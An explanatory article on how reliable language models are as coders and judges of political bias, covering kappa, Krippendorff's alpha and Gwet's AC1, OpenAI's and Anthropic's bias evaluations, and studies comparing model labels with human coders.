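# How reliable language models are as coders of sensitive political content

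## Coding political text, and what changes when a model does it

Content analysis is a social science method for turning text into data. A researcher who wants to know whether newspapers treat one party more harshly than another first writes down what counts as harsh treatment. Readers, called coders, then put each article in a category under those rules, and the researcher counts the results. The rules, with their definitions, exclusions and examples, make up the codebook.

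Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now code political text too. A researcher gives the model a codebook and a set of speeches or posts, and the model returns a label for each one. AI companies do the same with their own products, with one model answering political questions and the same model or another grading the answers for bias. A language model used as a coder is called a judge, especially when it grades other models. As was true long before language models, a label by itself is one reader's opinion, and it becomes usable data only when there is evidence that other coders, given the same codebook, would have chosen it too.

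### Coding one statement

A researcher might want to record the stance this invented social media post takes on a bill: "At last the Senate has a border bill. Shame it took ten years to write something this weak."

She first has to choose the unit, which is the stretch of text that gets one label. If she codes sentence by sentence, the post gets two labels, and they probably conflict, since the opening sounds pleased and the rest does not. If the unit is the whole post, each coder has to weigh the two halves. She then has to choose the categories. "Favours", "opposes" and "neither or unclear" would work, because every post fits exactly one of them.

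Most of the work goes into writing the codebook. An instruction to code "the writer's attitude to the bill" doesn't settle how to code a post that calls a border bill weak. The writer may want the bill voted down, or may want a tougher one but accept this one meanwhile. A workable rule might be to code a post as "opposes" only if the writer says or clearly implies that the bill should fail, and to code complaints that it does not go far enough as "neither or unclear". Another researcher could reasonably count those complaints as opposition, and would then report more opposition from the same posts.

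The researcher must still find out whether people can apply the rules the same way. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) recommends doing this in a fixed order. Coders first train on a small number of units, ideally from outside the material under study, while the researcher revises the instructions. In a formal pilot test, they then label about 30 units alone and without guidance. If they agree too seldom, the researcher trains them further or rewrites the codebook, and replaces a coder only in extreme cases. Once they agree often enough, full coding starts, and two or more coders independently label the same random sample of the real material, at least 50 units or a tenth of the total and rarely more than 300. The researcher publishes their agreement on that sample, separately for each variable. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's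 alpha correct for the agreement expected by chance.

Researchers can use the test to find faulty coding rules as well as to check that coders agree. Suppose two coders label 60 posts about a border bill and disagree on 12, ten of which complain that the bill is too weak. One rule is then causing most of the disagreement, and if this happens in the pilot, the researcher can fix the rule before anyone codes several thousand more posts. For disagreements that remain in the final data, she needs a stated procedure, such as a majority vote, an expert's ruling, a discussion or a random choice between the coders' labels.

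Researchers have often skipped much of this. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses from the communication literature of 1994 to 1998 and found that only 69 percent contained any report of agreement between coders. Of those, 59 percent gave no figure for specific variables and 74 percent did not report whether or how coders' discrepancies were resolved. The rules are still the right standard for a model coder, but human coding did not generally meet them.

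### Manifest and latent content

Manifest content is the information on the surface of a text, such as whether the border post names the Senate. A coder has to infer latent content, such as the post's stance on the bill. Bernard Berelson's much-cited 1952 definition limited content analysis to "the manifest content of communication". Analysts in the 1930s and 1940s had tried to code latent content too, but had trouble getting coders to agree.

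The gap widens with more sensitive categories. Consider another invented sentence: "These people have no business deciding who runs our country." Any two literate coders will agree that it doesn't name a party. But to decide whether it delegitimizes a group, in the sense of denying that the group has a rightful place in politics, each coder has to work out who "these people" are, whether they are a group or a handful of officials, and whether the writer is denying their standing or only expressing frustration. Lombard and colleagues explain that coders interpret latent content through their own mental schema, the assumptions they bring to a text. That makes it more important to show that the judgments are shared.

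Bias, extremism, propaganda and one-sidedness are almost entirely latent in this way. Political writers have good reason to imply hostile meanings rather than state them, because an open slur does them more harm than a hint. A researcher can raise agreement between coders by measuring something manifest, such as banned words or mentions of party names, but this leaves out most of what people mean by "extremist". Coders also bring political assumptions to the text, so a conservative and a liberal coder can each be consistent and still differ in a predictable direction.

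A coder who counts only explicit endorsements can miss partisan slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, audited ChatGPT in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Two model judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but they also detected partisan slant that varied with the user. The researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

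### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

A coder can be "reliable" in several senses. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a paper on agreement measures for a text-coding program, Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three by the source of error that each can expose. Stability is a coder's agreement with itself when it codes the same texts again. Reproducibility, which he calls "replicability" in this paper, is agreement between coders who work independently from the same instructions. It is low when individual coders are inconsistent or when they interpret the texts or instructions differently from one another. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard.

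Krippendorff ranks reproducibility as stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy. Accuracy has to be measured against a trusted standard, though, and such standards rarely exist. If one covered all the material, there would be no need to code it. He therefore prefers to measure reproducibility, under strict conditions. Coders must rely only on identical written instructions and may not discuss the task. They should be numerous and varied enough to represent the people who will have to interpret the results, and two "may not suffice". Choosing coders who are close acquaintances, or letting them settle doubts by consensus, raises measured agreement without improving the data.

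A common check on model judges, running the same judge several times over the same answers, tests only stability. A judge that treats every complaint that a bill is "weak" as opposition will probably repeat that error on every run, so the runs will agree. Turning off the randomness in a model's output can often make stability nearly perfect without improving the labels. To test reproducibility, a researcher needs a different coder, either a person or another model, working from the same codebook. Even then, two models that learned from much the same text may not be independent, like the close acquaintances Krippendorff describes.

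Accuracy tests have their own weakness, because they usually check a political label against one that somebody assigned earlier. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post test in which a reporter categorized chatbots' answers by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post then put each question to each chatbot five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, code the repeat answers. The model agreed with a reporter's categories in 98 percent of cases. This high agreement is good evidence that the model could imitate the Post's hand coding on short answers, but it is no evidence that a second person with different politics would have categorized the answers the same way. The five repetitions measured how consistent the chatbots' answers were, not how consistent the coder was.

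### Labelling people's text and grading models' answers

Models are used for two coding jobs that look alike but carry different risks. In the older one, a researcher has a model label text that people wrote, such as speeches, news stories or posts. The writers have no connection with the coder, and the category is often descriptive. The writer of the border post, for example, either wants the bill to pass or does not, even if it is hard to tell which.

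When a model grades another model's answers, the label usually includes a normative judgment. Calling an answer one-sided, for example, requires some view of which sides it should have covered. The parties are also less independent, since a single company may write the codebook, build the model under test and supply the judge. The company may also use the scores in training, in which case the model can pick up the judge's quirks.

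Many such evaluations rely on single-model grading, in which one judge assigns all the labels. This is cheap and simple, but it leaves no second set of labels to compare. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 from OpenAI, and each rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four of a user's answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones ChatGPT had written with its memory of the user switched on. The extra difference in slant that the team attributes to memory was roughly 0.1 points on that scale. Because the effect is so small, readers would want to know that it does not depend on one judge's ratings.

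### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

The standard example of single-model grading is the test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on October 9, 2025. OpenAI assembled about 500 prompts on 100 topics from US party platforms and from cultural disputes such as gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five prompts, running from "liberal charged" through "neutral" to "conservative charged". For example, the neutral prompt on the border is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the conservative charged prompt assumes the country is being invaded and proposes using the military. Anthropic has reported political bias assessments of its own models since February 2025, using its "Paired Prompts" method.

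OpenAI then studied its models' answers and derived five axes of bias from them:

- user invalidation, wording that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes
- user escalation, wording that takes up the political stance of the prompt and amplifies it
- personal political expression, where the model presents political opinions as its own
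- asymmetric coverage, the selective emphasis of one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for a single side
- political refusals, where the model declines a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave

Nearly all of this is latent content. Even a refusal, which is easy to spot, counts only if the reason for it was not valid. Whether coverage counts as asymmetric depends on which viewpoints the coder considers legitimate.

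GPT-5 thinking, a version of OpenAI's then-newest model that reasons before it answers, graded the answers. OpenAI instructed it to list the problems on each axis, score the axis, and then give a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30 percent lower for the GPT-5 models. Strongly charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

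OpenAI reports very little about the grader's own reliability. The company refined the definitions and instructions over repeated rounds so that the grader "reliably captured each bias dimension", and it used reference responses to validate the accuracy of the scores. A reference response is an answer that OpenAI created to illustrate the objectivity it wants, whereas a reference label is a verdict, usually a human one, on a particular text. With reference responses, the company could check that the grader gives low scores to answers that should get them, but these responses show little about how it handles borderline answers, where human coders would also disagree. They were also not an independent test, because OpenAI had already used them to guide the writing of the rubric.

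The reference responses did not score zero either. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, which may be right, but the grader may also be finding bias where most people would find none. Only human labels could distinguish the two explanations. The post includes no rate of agreement with human coders, no results from a second grader and no figures from repeat runs, so it offers no evidence even that the grader's scores are stable. It also simplifies the grader's instructions and omits the text under each axis, so an outside team cannot give its own coders the same codebook. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the four models tested.

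None of this makes the scores wrong, and the ranking of the models might well stay the same with a different grader. But the differences are small, since a 30% reduction in a score near 0.1 is about three hundredths of the scale. Averaging over 500 prompts would cancel out most of the grader's random errors but not a consistent bias.

The Post's test, in which 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments, makes it clearer how much the results depend on the coding. That result does not strictly contradict OpenAI's 0.01 percent, because Schaul asked policy questions and limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, while OpenAI's figure covers all traffic, most of it not political. OpenAI said that it could not replicate the Post's findings. Judging which codebook deserves more trust would require agreement figures from independent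 human coders for both, and neither publication includes them.

OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the company would publish more results from the bias testing in the coming months (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). Most of what has appeared since covers other topics. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader test of 596 prompts, again with GPT-5 Thinking as the only grader. The team samples five scores for each response and takes the median, which guards only against inconsistent scoring by the grader. To check the rubrics, the team had people label hypothetical responses as compliant or noncompliant, compared those labels with the verdicts under each rubric, and examined the mismatches by hand. This is much closer to what a content analyst would ask for, but Guo and Wolfe do not report how often the labels and verdicts matched.

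The bias section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers only gender stereotypes. The grader for that test is GPT-4o, "whose ratings were shown to be consistent with human ratings", so OpenAI does cite agreement with human raters for a test other than its political evaluation. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI calls itself a leader in the field based on its political evaluation from the previous fall. The page includes no newer scores and no agreement figure for the grader.

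## Measuring agreement beyond chance

OpenAI published no agreement figures for its political grader, but Anthropic published several for a similar test. The test's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, report that a Claude judge and a GPT-5 judge gave the same verdict on 92 percent of the cases they both graded. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, low enough that many content analysts would reject the data. High agreement can occur with a low kappa here because most of the answers passed, and judges that pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they can recognize a failure.

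### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same label, is easy to compute, but Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain why it should not be compared across studies. Coders who pick at random agree half the time with two labels and only a third of the time with three, so a codebook with fewer categories looks more reliable. Uneven labels can raise chance agreement even more. If 95 percent of the texts belong in one category and two coders hand out labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5 percent of the texts (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

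Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the expected agreement, a researcher multiplies the share of texts that one coder put in each category by the share that the other coder put there, then adds up the products. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

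Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement comes from pooling all the coders' labels and pairing them at random. An alpha of 0.8 therefore means the coders disagreed a fifth as much as randomly paired labels would.

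Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders, tolerates missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Alpha is 0.48 if the four ratings are treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. An alpha for a scale of political slant is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report which version they used.

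Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own labeling habits. If one judge calls far more answers biased than the other does, the expected agreement falls, which offsets part of a difference that a reliability test should catch. Artstein and Poesio agree that alpha is better for judging whether other coders would reproduce the labels, but they also see a use for kappa. When an optimistic and a pessimistic financial analyst both recommend a stock, their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists. Agreement between a judge quick to see bias against conservatives and another quick to see bias against liberals would be more convincing for the same reason. In practice, the two coefficients seldom differ by much.

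### One hundred answer pairs, worked by hand

Suppose two judges each grade 100 pairs of answers as even-handed or not. The counts are invented but close to Anthropic's result for Claude and GPT-5.

| | Judge B: even-handed | Judge B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: even-handed | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Judge A: not | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judges agree on 86 + 6 pairs, or 92 percent. Each judge labeled 90 percent of the pairs "even-handed", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which means the judges achieved 10 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

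For two coders and two labels, Krippendorff gives a short formula for alpha:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (a × b)

Here n is the number of labels assigned (200), d is the number of pairs on which the judges disagreed (8), and a and b are the number of times the judges used each label (180 and 20). Alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (180 × 20), which is also about 0.56.

Agreement is low only on the rare label, "not". Of the 10 pairs that judge A marked "not", judge B marked 6 the same way, or 60 percent. Of the 90 that judge A marked "even-handed", judge B agreed on 86, or 96 percent. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and both coders use it equally often, kappa is roughly the rate of agreement on that label. In this example kappa is exactly 6/10 − 4/90, or about 0.56.

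If the pairs had been evenly balanced, with both judges calling 46 even-handed and 46 "not" and still disagreeing on 8, the agreement would still be 92 percent. But the agreement expected by chance would drop to 50 percent, and kappa would rise to 0.84.

Bias evaluations usually resemble the first case, where one label is rare, because developers train their models to avoid obvious bias and most answers pass. The rare label is also the one readers care about. If a company reports that "10 percent of pairs were not even-handed", that figure is how often its judge used the label. In this example, a second judge would reject four in ten of those verdicts.

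### Krippendorff's thresholds

Krippendorff recommends rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, accepting data at 0.800 or above, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software manual that summarizes the 2019 edition of his textbook. Content analysts draw only tentative conclusions from data between the two values. The judges in the worked example would fail this test, but the same 92 percent agreement would pass if the labels were balanced.

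Krippendorff argues that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure of what they are studying. Coders therefore need to do more than beat chance, which almost any two literate people could do. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether the data fall short of perfect agreement by a tolerable amount. How much is tolerable depends on how the data will be used, and the ATLAS.ti manual advises stricter criteria where a person's life could depend on the result.

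They also want the researcher to account for sampling error. In the newspaper example, the alpha of 0.76 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below 0.800 was about 95 percent, and the probability that it was below 0.700 was only about 1 percent. The same data would therefore be acceptable for a study that required 0.700 but not for one that required 0.800. The worked example is much less precise. Its kappa of 0.56 has an interval of about 0.26 to 0.85 by the usual large-sample formula, because nearly all the information about the rare label comes from the 14 pairs that at least one judge marked "not".

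These thresholds are conventions, and nothing in the mathematics changes at 0.800. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Medical researchers often follow a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, which counts a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate and one between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial, and they generally regard anything above 0.4 as adequate. In a 2002 textbook on content analysis, Neuendorf found that everyone would accept 0.90, that most situations call for at least 0.80, and that experts disagree about lower values. Krippendorff offered the lower limit cautiously in 1980, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

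The objection is correct, but it mostly counts against using the thresholds as a pass mark. Even a disputed cutoff keeps researchers from choosing their own after seeing the result. The difference between two models' pass rates matters at least as much as the cutoff. Labels with an alpha of 0.7 may be good enough to distinguish a model that passes 66 percent of the time from one that passes 95 percent, but far too rough to distinguish 95 percent from 96.

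### Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation

Scores that close are common in the test Anthropic described in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published on November 13, 2025. The test is an automated version of the Paired Prompts method, in which a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. Anthropic combined 150 topics from US politics with nine types of task, such as arguing a case, assessing evidence or telling a funny story, to get 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures.

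Even-handedness is the main measure. The judge reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The rubric lists evidence and persuasiveness as criteria for arguments, and originality, execution and engagement for creative writing. A pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

The judge grades each answer separately for opposing perspectives, on a scale from 1 (a direct, confident argument) to 5 (so much hedging that the position is hard to make out). An answer counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives if the judge puts more than half its probability on 4 or 5. The judge grades refusals the same way, on a scale from full compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. Caveats and apologies do not make an answer a refusal.

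Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46 percent of answers, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 (35), Grok 4 (34) and Llama 4 (31). Anthropic first published 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it behind Grok 4 and Llama 4, and corrected the figure eleven days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, compared with 5 for Opus 4.1, 3 for Sonnet 4.5 and almost 0 for Grok 4.

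Anthropic gave its own models the standing instructions from its Claude.ai service, which tell Claude to be even-handed in politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these differences may have affected the results. It has released the prompts and the rubric, and researchers have since reused the rubric in 16 languages.

### What the grader checks found

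To check its judge, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models regrade each tested model's answers to 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the sample (kappa 0.55) and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent (kappa 0.76). Anthropic describes both kappas as moderate agreement. A strict content analyst would reject the first and draw only tentative conclusions from the second.

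Anthropic does not print a table of how the two judges' labels matched up, but a reader can estimate one from the kappa and the agreement rate. A kappa of 0.55 at 92 percent agreement implies an expected agreement of about 82 percent, as in the worked example. If both judges used the labels about equally often, they passed about 90 percent of pairs and agreed on only about 60 percent of the failures. The same calculation for the two Claude judges gives a pass rate nearer 85 percent and about 80 percent agreement on failures. The pass rates may differ because GPT-5 is a more lenient judge than either Claude model.

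Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports in its appendix that GPT-5 and Claude, acting as judges, differed most in their scores for Llama 4. When Anthropic looked at individual cases, it found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex and people have different views. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. The judges are applying different ideas of even-handedness, so a larger sample would not make them agree. A content analyst would add a rule for these cases to the codebook.

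Anthropic also reports that human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in "a similar pairwise evaluation", and concludes that models were substantially more consistent than people. The percentages don't support that conclusion without the graders' label frequencies and response options. If the graders used two labels equally often, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, well above the 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5. If they labeled 90 percent of the pairs even-handed, it gives a kappa of 0.17. Graders who had to say which answer was better would also disagree more often than graders who only had to say whether the two were equal.

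Anthropic notes that its classes are unbalanced, with most pairs even-handed, and suggests that a comparison with human agreement is therefore more informative than the raw percentages or the coefficients. This would be good advice if people had graded the same pairs under the same rubric. With a different set of pairs, the imbalance affects the comparison too.

Anthropic's other check compared the models' overall scores under each judge. The correlations between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as judges were above 0.99 for even-handedness, 0.89 for opposing perspectives and 0.91 for refusals. The correlations between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were 0.86, 0.76 and 0.82. Anthropic infers that the results did not depend strongly on the judge.

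This is reasonable evidence for the broad ranking, but it rests on only six models, and one model that scores far below the rest, as Llama 4 does, can produce a high correlation almost by itself. A correlation also ignores constant differences. If one judge scored every model 20 points lower than the other, the two would correlate perfectly. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered Claude's probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to make its labels match GPT-5's as closely as possible. It did this because GPT-5 does not reveal its probabilities, but fitting one coder to another raises their agreement without showing that they would have agreed independently.

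Anthropic has kept using the evaluation in 2026. Its update on election safeguards reported even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and referred readers to the same published method and dataset. In June the public notes still listed Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model in May, describes it as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models on bias and integrity. Comparisons across releases are only safe if the judge stays the same, because the leading scores differ by a point or two, while Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 percent of cases as judges.

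### Rare labels and Gwet's AC1

Some statisticians think kappa itself is at fault in cases like these. Coders can agree on almost everything and still get a low coefficient, a result known as the kappa paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94 percent of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is −0.03.

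Gwet blames the expected agreement. Kappa calculates it as if coders assigned every label at random, whereas real coders guess only when they are unsure. In Gwet's model a coder either knows the right label or tosses a coin. Coin tosses would divide the labels evenly, so very uneven labels are a sign that the coders did little guessing. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term for two categories:

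expected agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of texts that the coders, on average, put in one of the categories. In the worked example p is 0.9, so the expected agreement is only 0.18 and AC1 is 0.90. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), which compared the coefficients on quality ratings of medical trials, recommends AC1 for every such analysis.

Gwet's equations support a serious complaint about kappa, that it can be much lower when a category is rare even if the coders are just as accurate. If two coders each label 95 percent of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.81 when half the texts are biased but 0.45 when only 5 percent are.

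The labels, however, have become less trustworthy. Among 1,000 texts of which 50 are biased, each coder correctly flags about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950, so about half of the flags are now mistakes. Kappa is a poor measure of the coders' skill here, but its low value reflects a real problem with the data they produce.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values on similar grounds. Reliable coders have to be able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, coders can reach high agreement without doing so. The test is then whether they agree on the rare one. AC1 barely registers this, as three sets of 100 pairs with the same percent agreement show:

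| Pairs both judges marked "not" | Pairs on which they split | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 8 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 8 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |

In the last row, each judge flags four pairs and the judges never flag the same pair, yet AC1 is at its highest. Artstein, writing alone, gives a similar example from a search for passages about renaming genes. Only about 200 of 19,000 words were in such passages, so two annotators who picked completely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98 percent of the text.

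The choice of coefficient depends on how coders make mistakes. Gwet's coefficient assumes that coders guess at random on hard cases, which may be true of a doctor facing a difficult diagnosis. A model judge is more likely to pass by default any pair in which nothing stands out, and it may do so with complete confidence. Kappa and alpha are designed to expose that kind of coder, so they are better suited to evaluations of political bias. However, neither shows whether a low value comes from a vague codebook or from having too few failures to judge by.

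Publishing the four counts behind the percentage would settle much of the argument, because anyone could then compute every coefficient and the agreement on the rare label. The sample also has to contain enough failures. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. A label that both judges use 10 percent of the time therefore requires 500 pairs, and one they use 5 percent of the time requires 2,000. Anthropic's four best models failed on 3 to 6 percent of pairs, so a check on 250 prompts for each model gives very little evidence about whether two judges would agree on which answers were biased.

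## How closely models agree with human coders

Anthropic's checks compared one model's labels with another's. Studies that compare models with people seem to conflict. In some, the models barely reproduce the human labels, and in others they are more reliable than the humans. Differences in who or what produced the "human" labels, and in how often the people agreed with one another, explain much of this conflict.

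### Fourteen studies coded again

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is one of the fullest comparisons. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students at Harvard, chose one category from each of 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. They coded every text yes or no, as did 13 language models, from Mistral 7B, a small model released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. People and models used the same codebooks, and the three researchers did not discuss hard cases, so this was a test of reproducibility in Krippendorff's sense. They also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States to code 20 texts each.

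The three humans agreed with each other very unevenly:

| Category | Texts | Human alpha | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 0.87 | 99 |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate action | 0.75 | 93 |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88 |
| Finance | European Parliament summaries | 0.64 | 86 |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85 |
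| Climate as a security issue | United Nations speeches | 0.43 | 87 |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters to newspapers | 0.41 | 72 |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state media videos | 0.39 | 89 |
| Fund allocation | Speeches in Indian village assemblies | 0.38 | 85 |
| Commercial issues | Texts from a study of diplomacy | 0.37 | 90 |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.36 | 75 |
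| Adversary's domestic politics | Cold War advice to US presidents | 0.27 | 64 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70 |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53 |

By Krippendorff's thresholds, one of these 14 sets of labels is reliable, two are good enough for tentative conclusions, and the other 11 are too unreliable to use. On emotive rhetoric, the three coders agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

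In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most with each other, their alphas averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the human average was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of studies, the crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive humans are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that their patterns of agreement give no reason to prefer one to the other.

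A model that makes fewer random mistakes than human coders will agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each person independently picks the right one for 85 percent of texts. Two people will then agree on 74.5 percent of texts, while a model that is right 95 percent of the time will agree with each of them on 81.5 percent. However, a model that shares the people's mistakes would also score well, so agreement rates alone cannot show whether a model is more accurate than people or makes the same mistakes.

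### Texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues think most disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague rules, whether the coder is a human or a model. To test this, they set one human's labels aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two humans agreed, and measured how often the models matched the human they had set aside. In the more reliable studies, the models matched that human on 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent where they did not. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

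Based on the published agreement rates, when two human coders agreed, the third agreed with them about 92 percent of the time in the more reliable studies and 81 percent in the others. On clear texts, then, the average model did almost as well as a third person.

The models also disagreed with one another on the texts that human coders disagreed on, and so did specialists. When five political scientists with relevant expertise coded 20 texts from one of two studies, they agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed least.

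To test whether vague rules were causing disagreement, the team rewrote the codebook for the Cold War texts, where coders had to decide whether an adviser was discussing the adversary's domestic politics. The new version had sharper definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Human alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Some of the human gain may come from practice, because the same three people coded the same texts again and had written the new rules. The models had no such practice, so their improvement is better evidence that the rules helped. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

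The human coding in this comparison is weaker than a content analyst would want. The coders were the authors, three doctoral students at one university, who had no training or pilot round and may share assumptions that a more varied group would not. They wrote the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, which also coded the texts. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often, and that they did not compare models with trained experts.

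The researchers also repeated the exercise on three other data sets with detailed codebooks and original human labels. In one, on nostalgia in party politics, the original coders' average alpha was 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. In another, a set of political texts with six original coders, agreement was 0.45 among the humans and about 0.44 for the best models. So the low agreement among human coders in the main study is not simply the result of improvised codebooks.

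### Lower figures from Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu

A year earlier, a similar project had found much lower agreement. Yang (2025), summarizing *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, a paper written with Wang, Zhou and Xu, described the models' reliability against the original labels of published studies as "pretty low". Agreement among the models themselves was only moderate. Yang's summary gives no coefficients, but online reading notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, report alphas of 0.12 to 0.41 between models and original labels, and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models, for 15 models and 14 studies. These ranges are secondhand and should be treated with some caution, but they fit Yang's description.

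Newer models do not explain the gap. Six of the models that Nakamura and colleagues found comparable to humans came out between July 2024 and August 2025, before Yang's summary. Model size may explain the bottom of the range, but it is unlikely to explain why the top is only 0.41. The project included models with as few as 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and according to the notes, models with at least 12 billion produced more reliable labels.

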